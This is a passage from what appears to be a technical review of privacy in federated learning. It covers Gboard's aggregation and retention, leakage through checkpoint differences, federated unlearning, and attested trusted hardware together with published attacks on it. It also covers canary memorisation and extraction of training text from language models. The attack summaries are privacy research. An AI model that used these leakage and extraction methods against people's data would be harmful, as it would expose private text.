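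On the server, a short-lived program called an aggregator holds the decrypted update in memory and adds it to a total. The system writes nothing from the round to disk until a master aggregator has combined the totals from several aggregators. If an aggregator crashes, the system loses the updates from the phones connected to it, and if the master aggregator crashes, the round has to start again. A round of Gboard training took two or three minutes, so a crash wasted little work.

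A team separate from Gboard's runs the service. Zhang and colleagues report that it does not log individual updates or give anyone access to them, and that it enforces this with access lists, code reviews and a rule that more than one person must approve certain actions.

In 2024 Daly and colleagues still listed aggregation in memory as part of data minimisation. But their goals for later systems would allow user data in the cloud if only specific computations could reach it and if access ended immediately on request or after a short time.

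### What remains

Several things outlast the update:

| What remains | Where | Limits that Google describes |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | On the phone | Apps should cap storage, set an expiry date and encrypt the data |
| The combined model after each round, called a checkpoint | Server storage | Only engineers with permission for that project may open it |
| Measures of how well the model performed | Server storage | Summaries only, such as averages |
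| Operational records, such as how long phones trained and which errors occurred | Server logs | No persistent device identifiers |
| The update's effect on the model | Every later checkpoint | Differential privacy, for models that use it |

The examples stay on the phone until they expire, so the phone may train on them again in a later round. Deleting one update does not prevent the phone from sending a similar one the following week.

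Operational records can help a server separate totals into individual updates. In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) simulated a server that kept sending out the same model and knew how often each user had trained. From these counts and the round totals, the server could work out who had joined which round and then recover individual updates. The attack needs a separate count for each user, which is harder to compile if the records contain no persistent identifier.

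### What two checkpoints reveal

Anyone with two consecutive checkpoints can subtract one from the other. If phone $k$ has $n_k$ examples and sends the change $u_k$, the difference is

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k u_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

Subtracting the checkpoint before a round from the checkpoint after it gives the round's combined update. In the example, 0.51 − 0.50 gives +0.01, the weighted average of what the three phones sent. Deleting the combined update therefore achieves nothing if the provider keeps both checkpoints.

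Carrying steps over between rounds doesn't hide the combined update for long. If the server adds a fraction $\beta$ of its previous step to each new one, a third checkpoint is enough to remove it:

$$\text{combined update} = (w_{t+1} - w_t) - \beta\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

If the server adds noise for differential privacy before it saves the model, the difference contains that noise as well.

Anyone with access to the checkpoints can therefore work out the round totals and learn whatever those totals leak. Gboard's engineers may open the checkpoint from every round if their project permits it. A participant whose phone takes part in two consecutive rounds also receives two consecutive models, and could use them to attack the other participants' combined update. A provider can reduce the risk by keeping fewer checkpoints. With 500 phones per round, the difference between checkpoints 100 rounds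 apart combines about 50,000 contributions.

An attacker may not even need the parameters. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, compared the word predictions of two versions of a language model. They scored each phrase by how much more likely its words were under the newer model $M'$ than under the older model $M$:

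$$\text{score}(t_1 \dots t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, M'(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1}) - M(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1}) \,\big]$$

Researchers trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with another 25,000 tokens from a newsgroup about the Middle East. They searched for phrases starting with "Turkey" by comparing the two models, and the second result was "Turkey searched an American plane". The phrase appeared six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the comments. The same search on the newer model alone did not return it in the top 10,000 results.

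These models had trained centrally and thoroughly on the added text. A single federated round changes a model far less, so comparing predictions from consecutive rounds should reveal less. Someone who has the checkpoints, and not just their predictions, can use the stronger attacks on gradients instead.

Small corrections to a dataset can also leak information. *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (2023) showed experimentally that when only an attribute's value changes in a table of records, the shift in a model's confidence can reveal which records changed and how.

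### Learning from speech and deleting it

A provider can delete data promptly without federated learning. *ILASR* (Chennupati, Rao and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that Amazon built to keep its speech recognisers up to date. Voice assistant devices send encrypted recordings to the cloud, where a larger teacher model transcribes a selection of them without human help. The smaller speech recogniser then learns from these transcripts. The system uses each utterance once, deletes the audio within ten minutes and discards the gradients after updating the model.

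Engineers cannot rerun a bad update with other settings once the audio is deleted, but they can run several settings in parallel and keep the best result. After each round, the system also tests the new model and returns to the old one if accuracy has fallen.

Using data as it arrives had little effect on accuracy. Processing six months of speech in chronological order instead of shuffling it changed the error rate by less than 2% on every test set. There is a limit to how often the servers can combine their results, so each step has to cover a very large batch. Batches of 307,000 utterances worked about as well as batches of 9,000.

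The table shows the relative reduction in word errors after training on speech from the first half of 2021. Negative numbers mean more errors. In the version with replay, the model also trained on older, stored recordings that people had transcribed.

| Test recordings | With replay | Without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases that became much more common in 2021 | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| April to June 2021 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
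| General speech, 2021 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| General speech, 2020 | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| General speech, 2018–2019 | −1.2% | −2.6% |
| Messages, 2018–2019 | −2.8% | −3.4% |

The model learned new phrases well but got slightly worse at most older speech, and remedying that with replay requires an archive. The starting model also depended on stored data, having been trained on 480,000 hours of recordings, and the researchers had saved the 180,000 hours of 2021 audio to run the tests. Their results support short retention for keeping a good recogniser current, but provide no evidence that a company could build one from scratch this way.

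Amazon's design also minimises less at the point of collection than Gboard's, because the company receives the full recording, if only for minutes.

### Removing one person's influence

Deleting an update does not remove its effect on the model. If a person later asks a provider to erase their data, the provider may want to remove that effect, a process researchers call unlearning. The most reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without the person's data, but this is slow and expensive.

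Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, proposed a faster method called FedEraser, which needs the very updates that minimal retention deletes:

1. During training, the server stores every client's update at regular intervals, such as every second round.
2. When a client leaves, the server goes back to the initial model and applies the other clients' first stored updates.
3. For each later stored round, the remaining clients train briefly on the rebuilt model and send new updates.
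4. The server gives each new update the length of the same client's old one, adds them up and moves on to the next stored round.

If $U$ is the stored update and $\hat{U}$ the new one, the server uses

$$\tilde{U} = \lVert U \rVert \, \frac{\hat{U}}{\lVert \hat{U} \rVert}$$

Suppose a client's stored update is (3, 4), which has length 5, and its brief new training gives (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The server applies (4, 3), which has the direction of the new update and the length of the stored one. The new direction no longer reflects the departed client's influence on the model, and the stored length makes up for the skipped training. Liu and colleagues processed half the rounds and did half the local training in each, so they expected the method to be four times as fast as retraining.

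For the Gboard predictor, storing the updates from every second round would take about 4.2 TB. The disk space is affordable, but an intruder could run gradient inversion on the archived updates of hundreds of thousands of people. The server would also have to keep some identifiers to match each client's old and new updates. Secure aggregation would prevent the server from building the archive. The remaining clients must also be available to train again, which is realistic for ten hospitals but not for a million phones.

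Later methods kept the archive but tried to shrink it or use it better. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) describes two, Crab and Fast-FedUL, that store only the most important gradients. FedRecover uses stored gradients and models to estimate what the remaining clients would have sent, so those clients need to train only occasionally. As recently as August 2026, *Federated Unlearning Over Wireless Networks* proposed a design in which a base station stores past updates from all its users.

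### Unlearning without an archive

Other researchers have looked for ways to unlearn without any history. In *Federated Unlearning*, Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022) had the departing client remove its own influence from a copy of the model. The remaining clients then repaired that copy in a few rounds of ordinary training.

*NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove a departing client's influence from a model without the client's help or data. The server flips the sign of the weights in the model's first layer, which disrupts how the layers work together, and the remaining clients then train the model until it recovers. Much of the model's old structure survives, so recovery usually takes less work than training from scratch.

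*FedCARE* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) again relies on the departing client, which adjusts the model to do worse on its own data, while artificial examples generated from the model help preserve what the model learned from the other clients' data. Afterwards the remaining clients retrain only the final part of the network, which makes it harder for the model to relearn what it lost.

Li and colleagues compared several methods on a classifier of small photographs that ten clients had trained together. In the table, the membership score measures how well an attacker could tell whether the departed client's images had been in the training data, and 50% is no better than guessing. The last column comes from a separate test in which the client had planted a hidden trigger that made the model mislabel images, and it shows how often the trigger still worked after unlearning.

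| Method | What it needs | Time | Accuracy | Membership score | Trigger still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The remaining clients | 7,892 s | 80.4% | 50.3% | 0% |
| FedEraser | Stored updates | 1,466 s | 77.6% | 57.3% | 12.6% |
| NoT | The remaining clients | 4,078 s | 79.3% | 57.4% | 38.6% |
| FedOSD | Continued help from clients | 487 s | 79.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
| FedCARE | The departing client's data and help | 125 s | 80.0% | 50.4% | 0% |

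FedEraser was slower than two methods that store nothing, and it left more traces. Li and colleagues designed FedCARE, so other researchers need to confirm its lead. Their results for NoT also conflict with those of Khalil and colleagues, who found that NoT removed a trigger about as well as retraining, though they used a different network and different images.

Khalil and colleagues also tested FedEraser. It transferred 13.4 GB between clients and server, almost as much as the 13.5 GB for retraining, while NoT transferred 7.1 GB. The test put FedEraser at a disadvantage because the departing client had taken part since the first round, so there was no later model free of that client's influence to start from.

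On this evidence, a provider does not need to keep everyone's updates in case someone leaves. But the tests involved only ten clients, and the best-performing methods need help from the departing client, who may have wiped their phone or may be an attacker with no reason to cooperate.

Confirming that unlearning has worked is also difficult. In one of Khalil and colleagues' tests, a model retrained without the departed client still classified 83.1% of that client's images correctly, compared with 82.3% of ordinary test images. The model had never seen the client's images but had learned the same patterns from other people's. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, argue that unlearning should leave such shared patterns alone and remove only what the model memorised from the client. They also cite research that found current tests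 too weak to verify unlearning reliably.

Unlearning can expose the person who asked for it. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that their comparison of model versions can reveal removed data as well as added data. If a company retrains a keyboard model without one user's messages, anyone with both versions can search for phrases that have become less likely. The company cannot recall the old version from every phone at once, because some owners are slow to update and others may have copied it.

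### Debugging, poisoning and audits

An engineer with a central dataset can look up the example that broke a model. Google's engineers develop federated models on stand-in data, such as text from Wikipedia, and then rely on operational records of the steps each phone completed. If a phone finished training but failed to upload, the network was probably at fault, and if it failed right after loading the model, the problem was probably in the model. The engineers found phones training when they should not have been, and drop-out rates much higher than expected. They can use such records to find software faults, but not to work out why a model has learned an odd suggestion.

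Deletion also makes poisoning harder to investigate. By comparing checkpoints, a provider might find the round in which a harmful behaviour appeared, but it could not tell which update caused it. Google's attestation check is meant to keep fake devices out beforehand. It does not stop people who manipulate a model by typing on genuine phones, a risk that *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* does not address.

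The provider can still go back to a checkpoint from before the attack, but it loses all the training on honest updates since then. The Gboard predictor completed 3,000 rounds in five days, so losing 1,000 of them would set training back by less than two days. For a small model this is a modest loss, if somebody notices the problem soon enough and a clean checkpoint still exists.

The provider may also not know who took part, which makes it harder to audit the model for bias. Google's system trained only on phones that had at least 2 GB of memory and were on an unmetered connection, which most people in some countries rarely have. Owners of cheap phones may therefore have had less influence on the model. Google relied on live tests of finished models to detect any harm, and had seen none by 2019.

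The system can also send a model to phones, which measure its accuracy on their own data and report the results for aggregation. But comparing accuracy between groups would require each phone to store its owner's group, and the provider would have to collect that information or ask for it. Keeping the updates would not solve this, since they are not labelled with the owner's income or ethnicity.

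A controller that must demonstrate GDPR compliance cannot produce a deleted update as evidence. It can instead keep records of the process, such as the reviewed code, the access rules, the retention settings and the number of phones in each total. None of these needs to contain anyone's update. They show what the approved program does, but an auditor must still establish that the provider ran only that program.

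### Why phones cannot check

Suppose one server deletes every update after adding it to the total, and another does the same but first copies each update to a spare disk. Both send the phones the same tasks and the same new model. A phone receives only those messages, so no test it could run on them would distinguish the two servers.

A server can copy the updates without breaking the protocol. Daly and colleagues note that an honest-but-curious server "might store and post-process all data received". They acknowledge that users and outside auditors have few ways to verify what happens on the server in current federated systems.

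Secure aggregation makes it less important whether the server deletes updates, because a server that copies masked updates gains little from them. Without secure aggregation, phone owners have to trust the provider to delete them. Publishing the server's code would help only if phones could confirm that the server was running it, which requires hardware that can prove which program it has loaded.

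## Letting devices verify how the server handles their data

Phones cannot verify what a federated server does with their data, so in 2024 Daly and colleagues proposed running the server's programs inside protected hardware that can prove which code it has loaded. A phone that can check this code could upload encrypted training examples and leave the training to the server.

### Trusted hardware and attestation

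A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer that runs a program while hiding the program's memory from the machine's owner. The main versions for servers, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software that shares a physical server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and is designed to keep out the hypervisor, the software that manages the server's virtual machines.

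Encryption alone would not tell a phone which program is running. Remote attestation does this in four steps:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the system computes hashes of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. The program creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for it, and a private key for decryption, which stays in protected memory.
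3. The processor signs a report that links the hashes to the public key. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature.
4. The phone checks the signature, compares the hashes with those of software it accepts, and encrypts its data with the public key.

A hash is useful only if people can find out what the program does. The provider therefore publishes the source code with build instructions that reproduce the same program, so anyone can compute the hash and check that it matches. The code can still contain bugs. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) notes that attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct".

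### The ledger and the access policy

Training uses many machines and lasts much longer than a phone stays connected, so a phone cannot check every program. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the phone checks only one program, called the ledger. The ledger runs in a TEE, holds the decryption keys and controls which other programs receive them. Google has since replaced the ledger with a key management service with a similar role.

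Before uploading anything, the phone downloads the ledger's attestation report, its public key and an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the data, the order in which they run, the settings that affect privacy and the number of times each program may use the data. If the report and the policy pass its checks, the phone encrypts its data with a fresh random key and encrypts that key with the ledger's public key. It also binds the policy to the encrypted key so that nobody can substitute a more permissive one. The upload then goes into ordinary storage, where the provider can copy it but not read it.

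A program that needs the data sends the ledger the encrypted key and its own attestation report. If the program and its settings match the policy, the ledger releases the key and records the use. Programs in the middle of the sequence must encrypt their results before passing them on. Only the last program may release unencrypted results, normally with noise added for differential privacy.

The three clients from the earlier examples have the values 5, 3 and 9. Suppose the policy allows one program to sum the values, add noise and release the result once, and that the ledger's key expires after 30 days.

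| Day | Event | Ledger's response | What the provider can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client 1 uploads its encrypted 5 | None needed | The policy, but not the value |
| 3 | A program that prints individual values requests the key | Refuses, because the program is not in the policy | Nothing new |
| 5 | The approved program requests the keys for all three uploads | Releases them and records one use | 18, which is the total of 17 plus noise |
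| 6 | The approved program requests the keys again | Refuses, because the policy allows one use | Nothing new |
| 31 | The ledger's key expires | Deletes its private key | Nothing new |

The limit on uses matters because each run adds fresh noise. Without it, the provider could cut the noise to a tenth by averaging 100 releases of the same total. It could also run the program with and without client 1 and compare the totals. The provider could not evade the limit by restarting the ledger to erase its records, because the private key is in the same memory and would be erased too.

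The 30-day limit is weaker because a TEE has no trustworthy clock of its own, so the ledger relies on the time the provider gives it. Phones do not upload if that time is clearly wrong, but the provider could supply old times after the upload to keep the key from expiring. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify expiry in the newer system either. Client 1's owner can therefore check the single-use limit but has to trust the provider about the deletion date. Eichner and colleagues also left it to future work to let people delete an upload early.

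A dishonest provider might show most phones a strict policy and a few phones a lax one. To prevent this, phones can require proof that the policy and the ledger's software appear in a public transparency log, a list that operators can add entries to but can't remove them from unnoticed. Google uses a log run by an independent non-profit organisation. Anyone can read it and find every policy that a phone might accept, without examining individual phones.

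### The new definition of federated learning

The 2019 definition of federated learning required each client to store its raw data locally and not transfer it. Daly and colleagues dropped this condition in 2024. Under their definition, a complete system must instead let clients keep "full control over their data", including which computations may use the data and how far those computations anonymise the results. Their table summarising the change over three periods is condensed here.

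| Principle | 2017–2020 | 2021–2024 | Goal from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Data stay on devices, which send focused updates for immediate aggregation | Cryptography or trusted hardware can also hide individual updates from the provider | Data may be on the device or in the cloud, if access is verifiably limited to specific computations and ends on request or soon afterwards |
| Anonymisation | No formal guarantee | Differential privacy, but the most accurate version requires trust in the server | The same accuracy, with protection even from a malicious provider |
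| Transparency and control | People can choose whether to take part and may be able to inspect software on the device | People can also read the source code of some systems | People can read a summary of each computation and choose which to allow, or let an organisation choose for them |
| Verification | Possible but difficult for software on the device | No change | Devices and servers check each other's code |

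The first row changes the test for minimisation from where the data are to who can use them and for what. Google's researchers had practical reasons for the change. Phones and their connections limited federated training to models of about 10 to 20 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, a 20-million-parameter model takes up 80 MB and a billion-parameter model takes up 4 GB, and training needs extra memory. Training only a small part of a large model would raise the limit, but Daly and colleagues thought that models with billions of parameters would still be too large.

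Another aim was to stop coordinating phones in rounds. The old server had to wait for enough phones to connect and then decide when to drop slow ones, which made faults hard to trace and favoured phones that were often available. If phones upload their data in advance, the server can train at any time.

A provider can use TEEs without collecting raw data. Eichner and colleagues describe one version in which phones still compute updates and the protected server programs only combine them. In another, the phones upload encrypted examples and the server computes the updates as well as combining them. Google's newest training system uses the second version.

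### What companies have deployed

Google has described three uses of this design. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes using it to find words missing from Gboard's vocabulary. Cheu and colleagues described using it to sort transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends it to training Gboard's language models.

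| Use | What phones upload in encrypted form | What outsiders can inspect | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | Typed words missing from the phone's dictionary | The server software and the access policy | Common words with approximate counts |
| Recorder topics | Transcripts | The server software and privacy settings, but not necessarily the instructions for sorting transcripts | The approximate share of each topic |
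| Gboard models | Training examples | The training program, but not all the settings and per-person processing supplied while it runs | Models trained with added noise |

The word-finding system discovered 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, whereas the previous method took weeks to run and often failed in languages with few users. The previous method added noise on each phone, in case the server looked at individual messages. The new system needs much less noise because it adds noise only to the combined counts.

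For Recorder, a language model with four billion parameters reads each transcript inside a TEE and assigns it a topic. The software clears the model's working memory after each transcript so that one person's words cannot affect how the model processes the next transcript. Phones do not have to run the model, and Google receives only the noisy totals.

In the old training system for a Japanese Gboard model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point over 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed. Most of the others never received a task, and many that did were interrupted. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Phones do much less work to encrypt examples than to train on them, so few failed to finish.

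The wider coverage also improved anonymisation, because the system needs less noise to hide a person's data when that data enters the training less often. Both versions of the Japanese model trained for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions per round, or 19.5 million contributions for each version. On average, each phone contributed about 2.3 times in the old system, and each upload was used about 1.1 times in the new one. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, each phone's data entered the training at most three times, compared with up to eight before, and engineers could give the same privacy guarantee with 46% less noise.

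In a live test with 3.5 million phones per group, an English model trained with the new system performed about as well as the one in use. Its privacy loss was a third as large on the researchers' measure, and training took three weeks instead of two months. But by September 2026, the largest model Google had trained this way had 10 million parameters, a size phones could already handle. The results support the claims about speed, coverage and anonymisation, but do not yet show that the system can train large models.

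Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute also use TEEs or similar hardware to run large language models on people's requests. Daly, Xiao and colleagues note that the three differ in how much outsiders can inspect. These services do not train models. Meta has also used TEEs for training, in a system called Papaya, where phones compute their own updates and the protected server combines them. Eichner and colleagues write that Papaya does not let outsiders verify what the server does.

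### Attacks on trusted hardware

Researchers published several attacks on TEEs in 2025 and 2026. Many require control of the server or physical access to it, which is hard for an outsider to get but not for a provider that runs its own data centres. The provider is also the party that phones are supposed to be able to check.

Some attacks use only software. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that interferes with how AMD processors route memory during startup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, a malicious host can use it to read and change protected memory and to forge attestation reports. The Hacker News (2026) describes two more attacks on AMD servers, Mior and Skyfall, which both require control of the hypervisor. AMD listed fixes dated 12 August and planned to send server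 makers further firmware in November and December. It rated another flaw, StackWarp, as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025.

Chipmakers can often fix such flaws with new firmware. Google's access policies can require a minimum firmware version, so the key service can withhold keys from machines that lack the update.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In TEE.fail, published in October 2025, the attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data that passes through. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets. Fixing this requires changing the processor itself. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) puts the cost of such attacks at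 under $1,000, though Eichner and colleagues had excluded physical attacks from their 2024 design partly because of the "very high degree of sophistication" they required.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a later device that makes the memory module discard new data, without needing to read the memory. The processor then goes on using old data that still decrypts correctly. The researchers used the device to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX. A phone that received such a report might trust a machine that offered no protection.

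The chipmakers do not promise to stop physical attacks. In reply to TEE.fail, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation because such attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) gave the same reason.

*TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres make it difficult to install these devices. This helps against burglars, but not against the company that runs the building, because the guards work for it. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop an earlier attack called Battering RAM, lists maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server and says the attack would leave no trace. *Proof of Cloud* proposes that servers also prove which cloud company's hardware they run on. That would reveal whether a server was really a machine in someone's garage, but it would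 not protect a phone owner from the cloud company itself.

Other attackers leave the protection intact and use side channels, which are signals such as timing or memory use that the hardware does not hide. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, found several in Google's platform. In one example, the system counts which apps people use on which kind of phone. The attacker surrounds the target with fake users who report only Android phones, then measures the encrypted message that one server program sends to another. The message is 190 bytes long if the target reports Reddit on Android, which is already in the list, and 217 bytes if the target reports Reddit on iOS, which adds a new entry. The attacker learns which kind of phone the target has without decrypting anything. Adding noise to the final result does not prevent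 this, because the leak happens earlier.

Google now adds a random amount of padding to these messages. The researchers also proposed a way to disguise changes in memory use, but leaks through timing and memory access patterns remain unsolved.

*TDXRay*, a 2026 study by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, demonstrated side channels of this kind on Intel's TDX. Intel replied that programmers can prevent the leaks by following its guidance on writing software. AMD described the techniques as known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protections. Both companies leave it to the people who write the programs inside the TEE to prevent the leaks.

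Attestation can also fail if the phone connects to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could show the client a genuine server's report while diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

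Despite these attacks, a TEE still offers more protection than an ordinary server. A provider with ordinary servers can save people's updates by changing a line of code, while a provider using a TEE has to exploit a flaw or tamper with its own hardware, which is harder to do by accident or to explain afterwards. But the reliability of the proof that a phone receives still depends on the security of the chip and of the building that houses it.

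### Whether encrypted uploads count as minimisation

The case for counting them is that the provider cannot read any individual's data. Daly and colleagues argue that this holds under both definitions, and that encryption and TEEs now enforce it instead of the location of the computation. The original design also protected data less than it appeared to, because readable updates are vulnerable to gradient inversion. Eichner and colleagues add that storing encrypted updates "does not meaningfully increase the attack surface" compared with combining them in memory immediately.

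The last argument was about updates, and it assumed that the hardware works and that nobody physically attacks it. If the protection fails, raw examples expose more than updates do, and they expose many more people. An intruder on the server of the old Gboard system could have captured about 6,500 updates in one round, while an intruder with the keys to the Japanese training run could have read the examples in 17.8 million uploads.

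The new training system does better on one of the four parts of minimisation that Google's researchers set out in 2021, limited access, provided that the TEEs remain secure, but worse on the other three. Phones send training examples instead of updates made from them, the server waits until it has collected millions of uploads before combining any, and the encrypted data stays in storage for days or weeks instead of minutes. Whether the encrypted uploads are still personal data when the provider holds them is a separate legal question.

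Another objection is that the provider still controls what it computes. Google writes the access policies, signs them to declare that they protect privacy, and supplies the software that checks them on the phone. Phones could require a second signature from an independent auditor, but as of March 2025 Google's production system did not use this option. Outsiders can use the public log to discover a bad policy, but not to block one. People can opt out of Gboard training, but this falls short of the 2024 goals, which included letting them choose between individual computations.

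The policies also leave some of the computation private. Cheu and colleagues explain that a policy does not need to specify how the server processes each person's data before aggregation, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever that step does. This reasoning is sound for anonymisation, but minimisation depends on purpose. An outsider who cannot see the language model's instructions cannot tell whether it is sorting transcripts by topic or by the speaker's state of health. The noise would protect each speaker in either case, but someone who agreed to the first use might well object to the second.

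The provider also chose the computations in earlier federated systems, and outsiders could see even less of what the server did, so the new design is an improvement in that respect. But TEEs can also protect updates, so raw data does not have to leave the phone. In *ExclaveFL* (2024), for example, participants in federated training publish signed attestation reports that others can audit, which slowed training by at most 9% in the paper's tests.

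Uploading raw examples therefore needs a separate justification. Training a model with billions of parameters would be one, because phones cannot do it. For the small Gboard models, Google can cite better coverage and a finished model that reveals less about each person, but it gets these benefits by collecting more data from each phone and from more phones.

Phones can upload less by filtering data before encrypting it. The word-finding system does this well because it needs only words missing from the phone's dictionary. Language models learn from words in context, so a phone that helps train one has to send more of what its owner typed.

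## What the trained model can still reveal

Even if a provider can read only the totals of the updates, deletes them on time and can prove both, it still has to release the model, which may have memorised what someone typed. Preventing that is a matter of anonymisation rather than data minimisation.

### How a model memorises a rare phrase

Many people type "see you" and follow it with different words, so their updates pull the model in different directions and the average reflects common usage. If only one person types "the alarm code is 4417", no other phone's update counteracts theirs. Averaging over a thousand phones makes that person's influence on one round small, but their phone may join many rounds and push the model the same way each time. Eventually the model may suggest 4417 to anyone who types "the alarm code is".

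*The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a way to measure this. Researchers add invented phrases, called canaries, to the training data and then check how strongly the trained model favours them. If a canary ranks $r$-th in likelihood among a set $Y$ of possible phrases of the same form, its exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |Y| - \log_2 r$$

There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes. A code that ranks first has an exposure of 13.3, one that ranks 100th has 6.6, and one that ranks 5,000th, about the average rank expected by chance, has 1.

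Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, used canaries to compare central and federated training. They divided posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow among about 392,000 simulated users and planted 90 canaries of five random words, each shared by 4 to 103 users. They counted how many canaries the model ranked above two million random alternatives, and how many it completed from the first word alone.

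| Training method | Ranked first | Completed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, shuffled text | 52–54 | 42–45 | 24.0–24.1% |
| Central, text grouped by user | 37–51 | 19–39 | 23.7–24.1% |
| Federated averaging, shuffled text | 65–69 | 56–58 | 24.6% |
| Federated averaging, text grouped by user | 19–26 | 0–2 | 24.3–24.5% |

In this test, federated averaging made memorisation worse when the text was shuffled across the simulated phones. It reduced memorisation considerably when each phone held one person's text, as real phones do, because the copies of a canary were then on a few phones and affected few updates, instead of being spread over many. Even then, the model still ranked about a quarter of the canaries first.

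### Extracting text from larger models

The model in that experiment had only 1.3 million parameters, and larger language models tend to memorise more. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of some books from one of four commercial models, although most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. Famous books probably appear many times in training data, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would reveal a message that one person typed once.

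In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the data used to fine-tune four models of one to two billion parameters. Each detail appeared between 1 and 50 times, and the simulated attacker knew the text that came before it. With ordinary training, the attacker recovered from LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B at least half of the details that appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B reached that recovery rate only for details that appeared 50 times. VaultGemma-1B, which Google had originally trained with differential privacy, never reached it.

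The same danger exists when organisations adapt a large model together. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that one participant could recover another's text by prompting the shared model with the beginning of a passage.

Extraction tests can overstate memorisation, because a good model can predict some text it was not trained on. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 2 32B complete passages from Wikipedia. It correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of passages in its training data, but also for about 1.8% of similar passages outside it. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore not evidence of memorisation. Extraction tests can also miss memorised text, so a passage that nobody manages to extract may still be in the model.

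Canary results also depend on how researchers plant the canaries. Researchers at OpenAI found that canaries that appeared only twice looked memorised when other canaries in the same data appeared up to 64 times, but not when every canary appeared twice. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models barely memorised a secret if it was visible in the input during training, since they could copy it instead. A provider that plants one kind of canary and finds no leak therefore cannot assume that other data is safe.

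### Differential privacy

Tests cannot rule out a better attack. Differential privacy instead limits what any attack on the model could achieve. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person's data, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

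The procedure includes random noise, so the same data can produce many different models. The formula requires the chance of any result to be nearly the same with or without one person's data. A smaller $\varepsilon$ sets a tighter limit on this difference, and $\delta$ allows for a very small probability that the limit fails.

Engineers can apply the definition to a single example, such as one sentence (example-level privacy), or to everything one person contributes (user-level privacy). Example-level privacy gives little protection to someone who has typed an alarm code in 50 messages, because the limit for 50 examples is $50\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues chose user-level privacy for Gboard for this reason. User-level privacy suits federated learning because each phone computes one update from all its examples, so capping that update caps the person's whole contribution to the round.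 A hospital's update combines data from many patients, so the hospital would have to cap each patient's contribution before combining them.

User-level privacy gives weak protection to a secret that many people type. Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020), in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, calculate that a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-8}$ for one person weakens to $\varepsilon = 16$ and $\delta = 0.53$ for a group of 16. They add that a keyboard may need to learn phrases that enough people use, especially to serve smaller groups well.

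### Clipping, summing and adding noise

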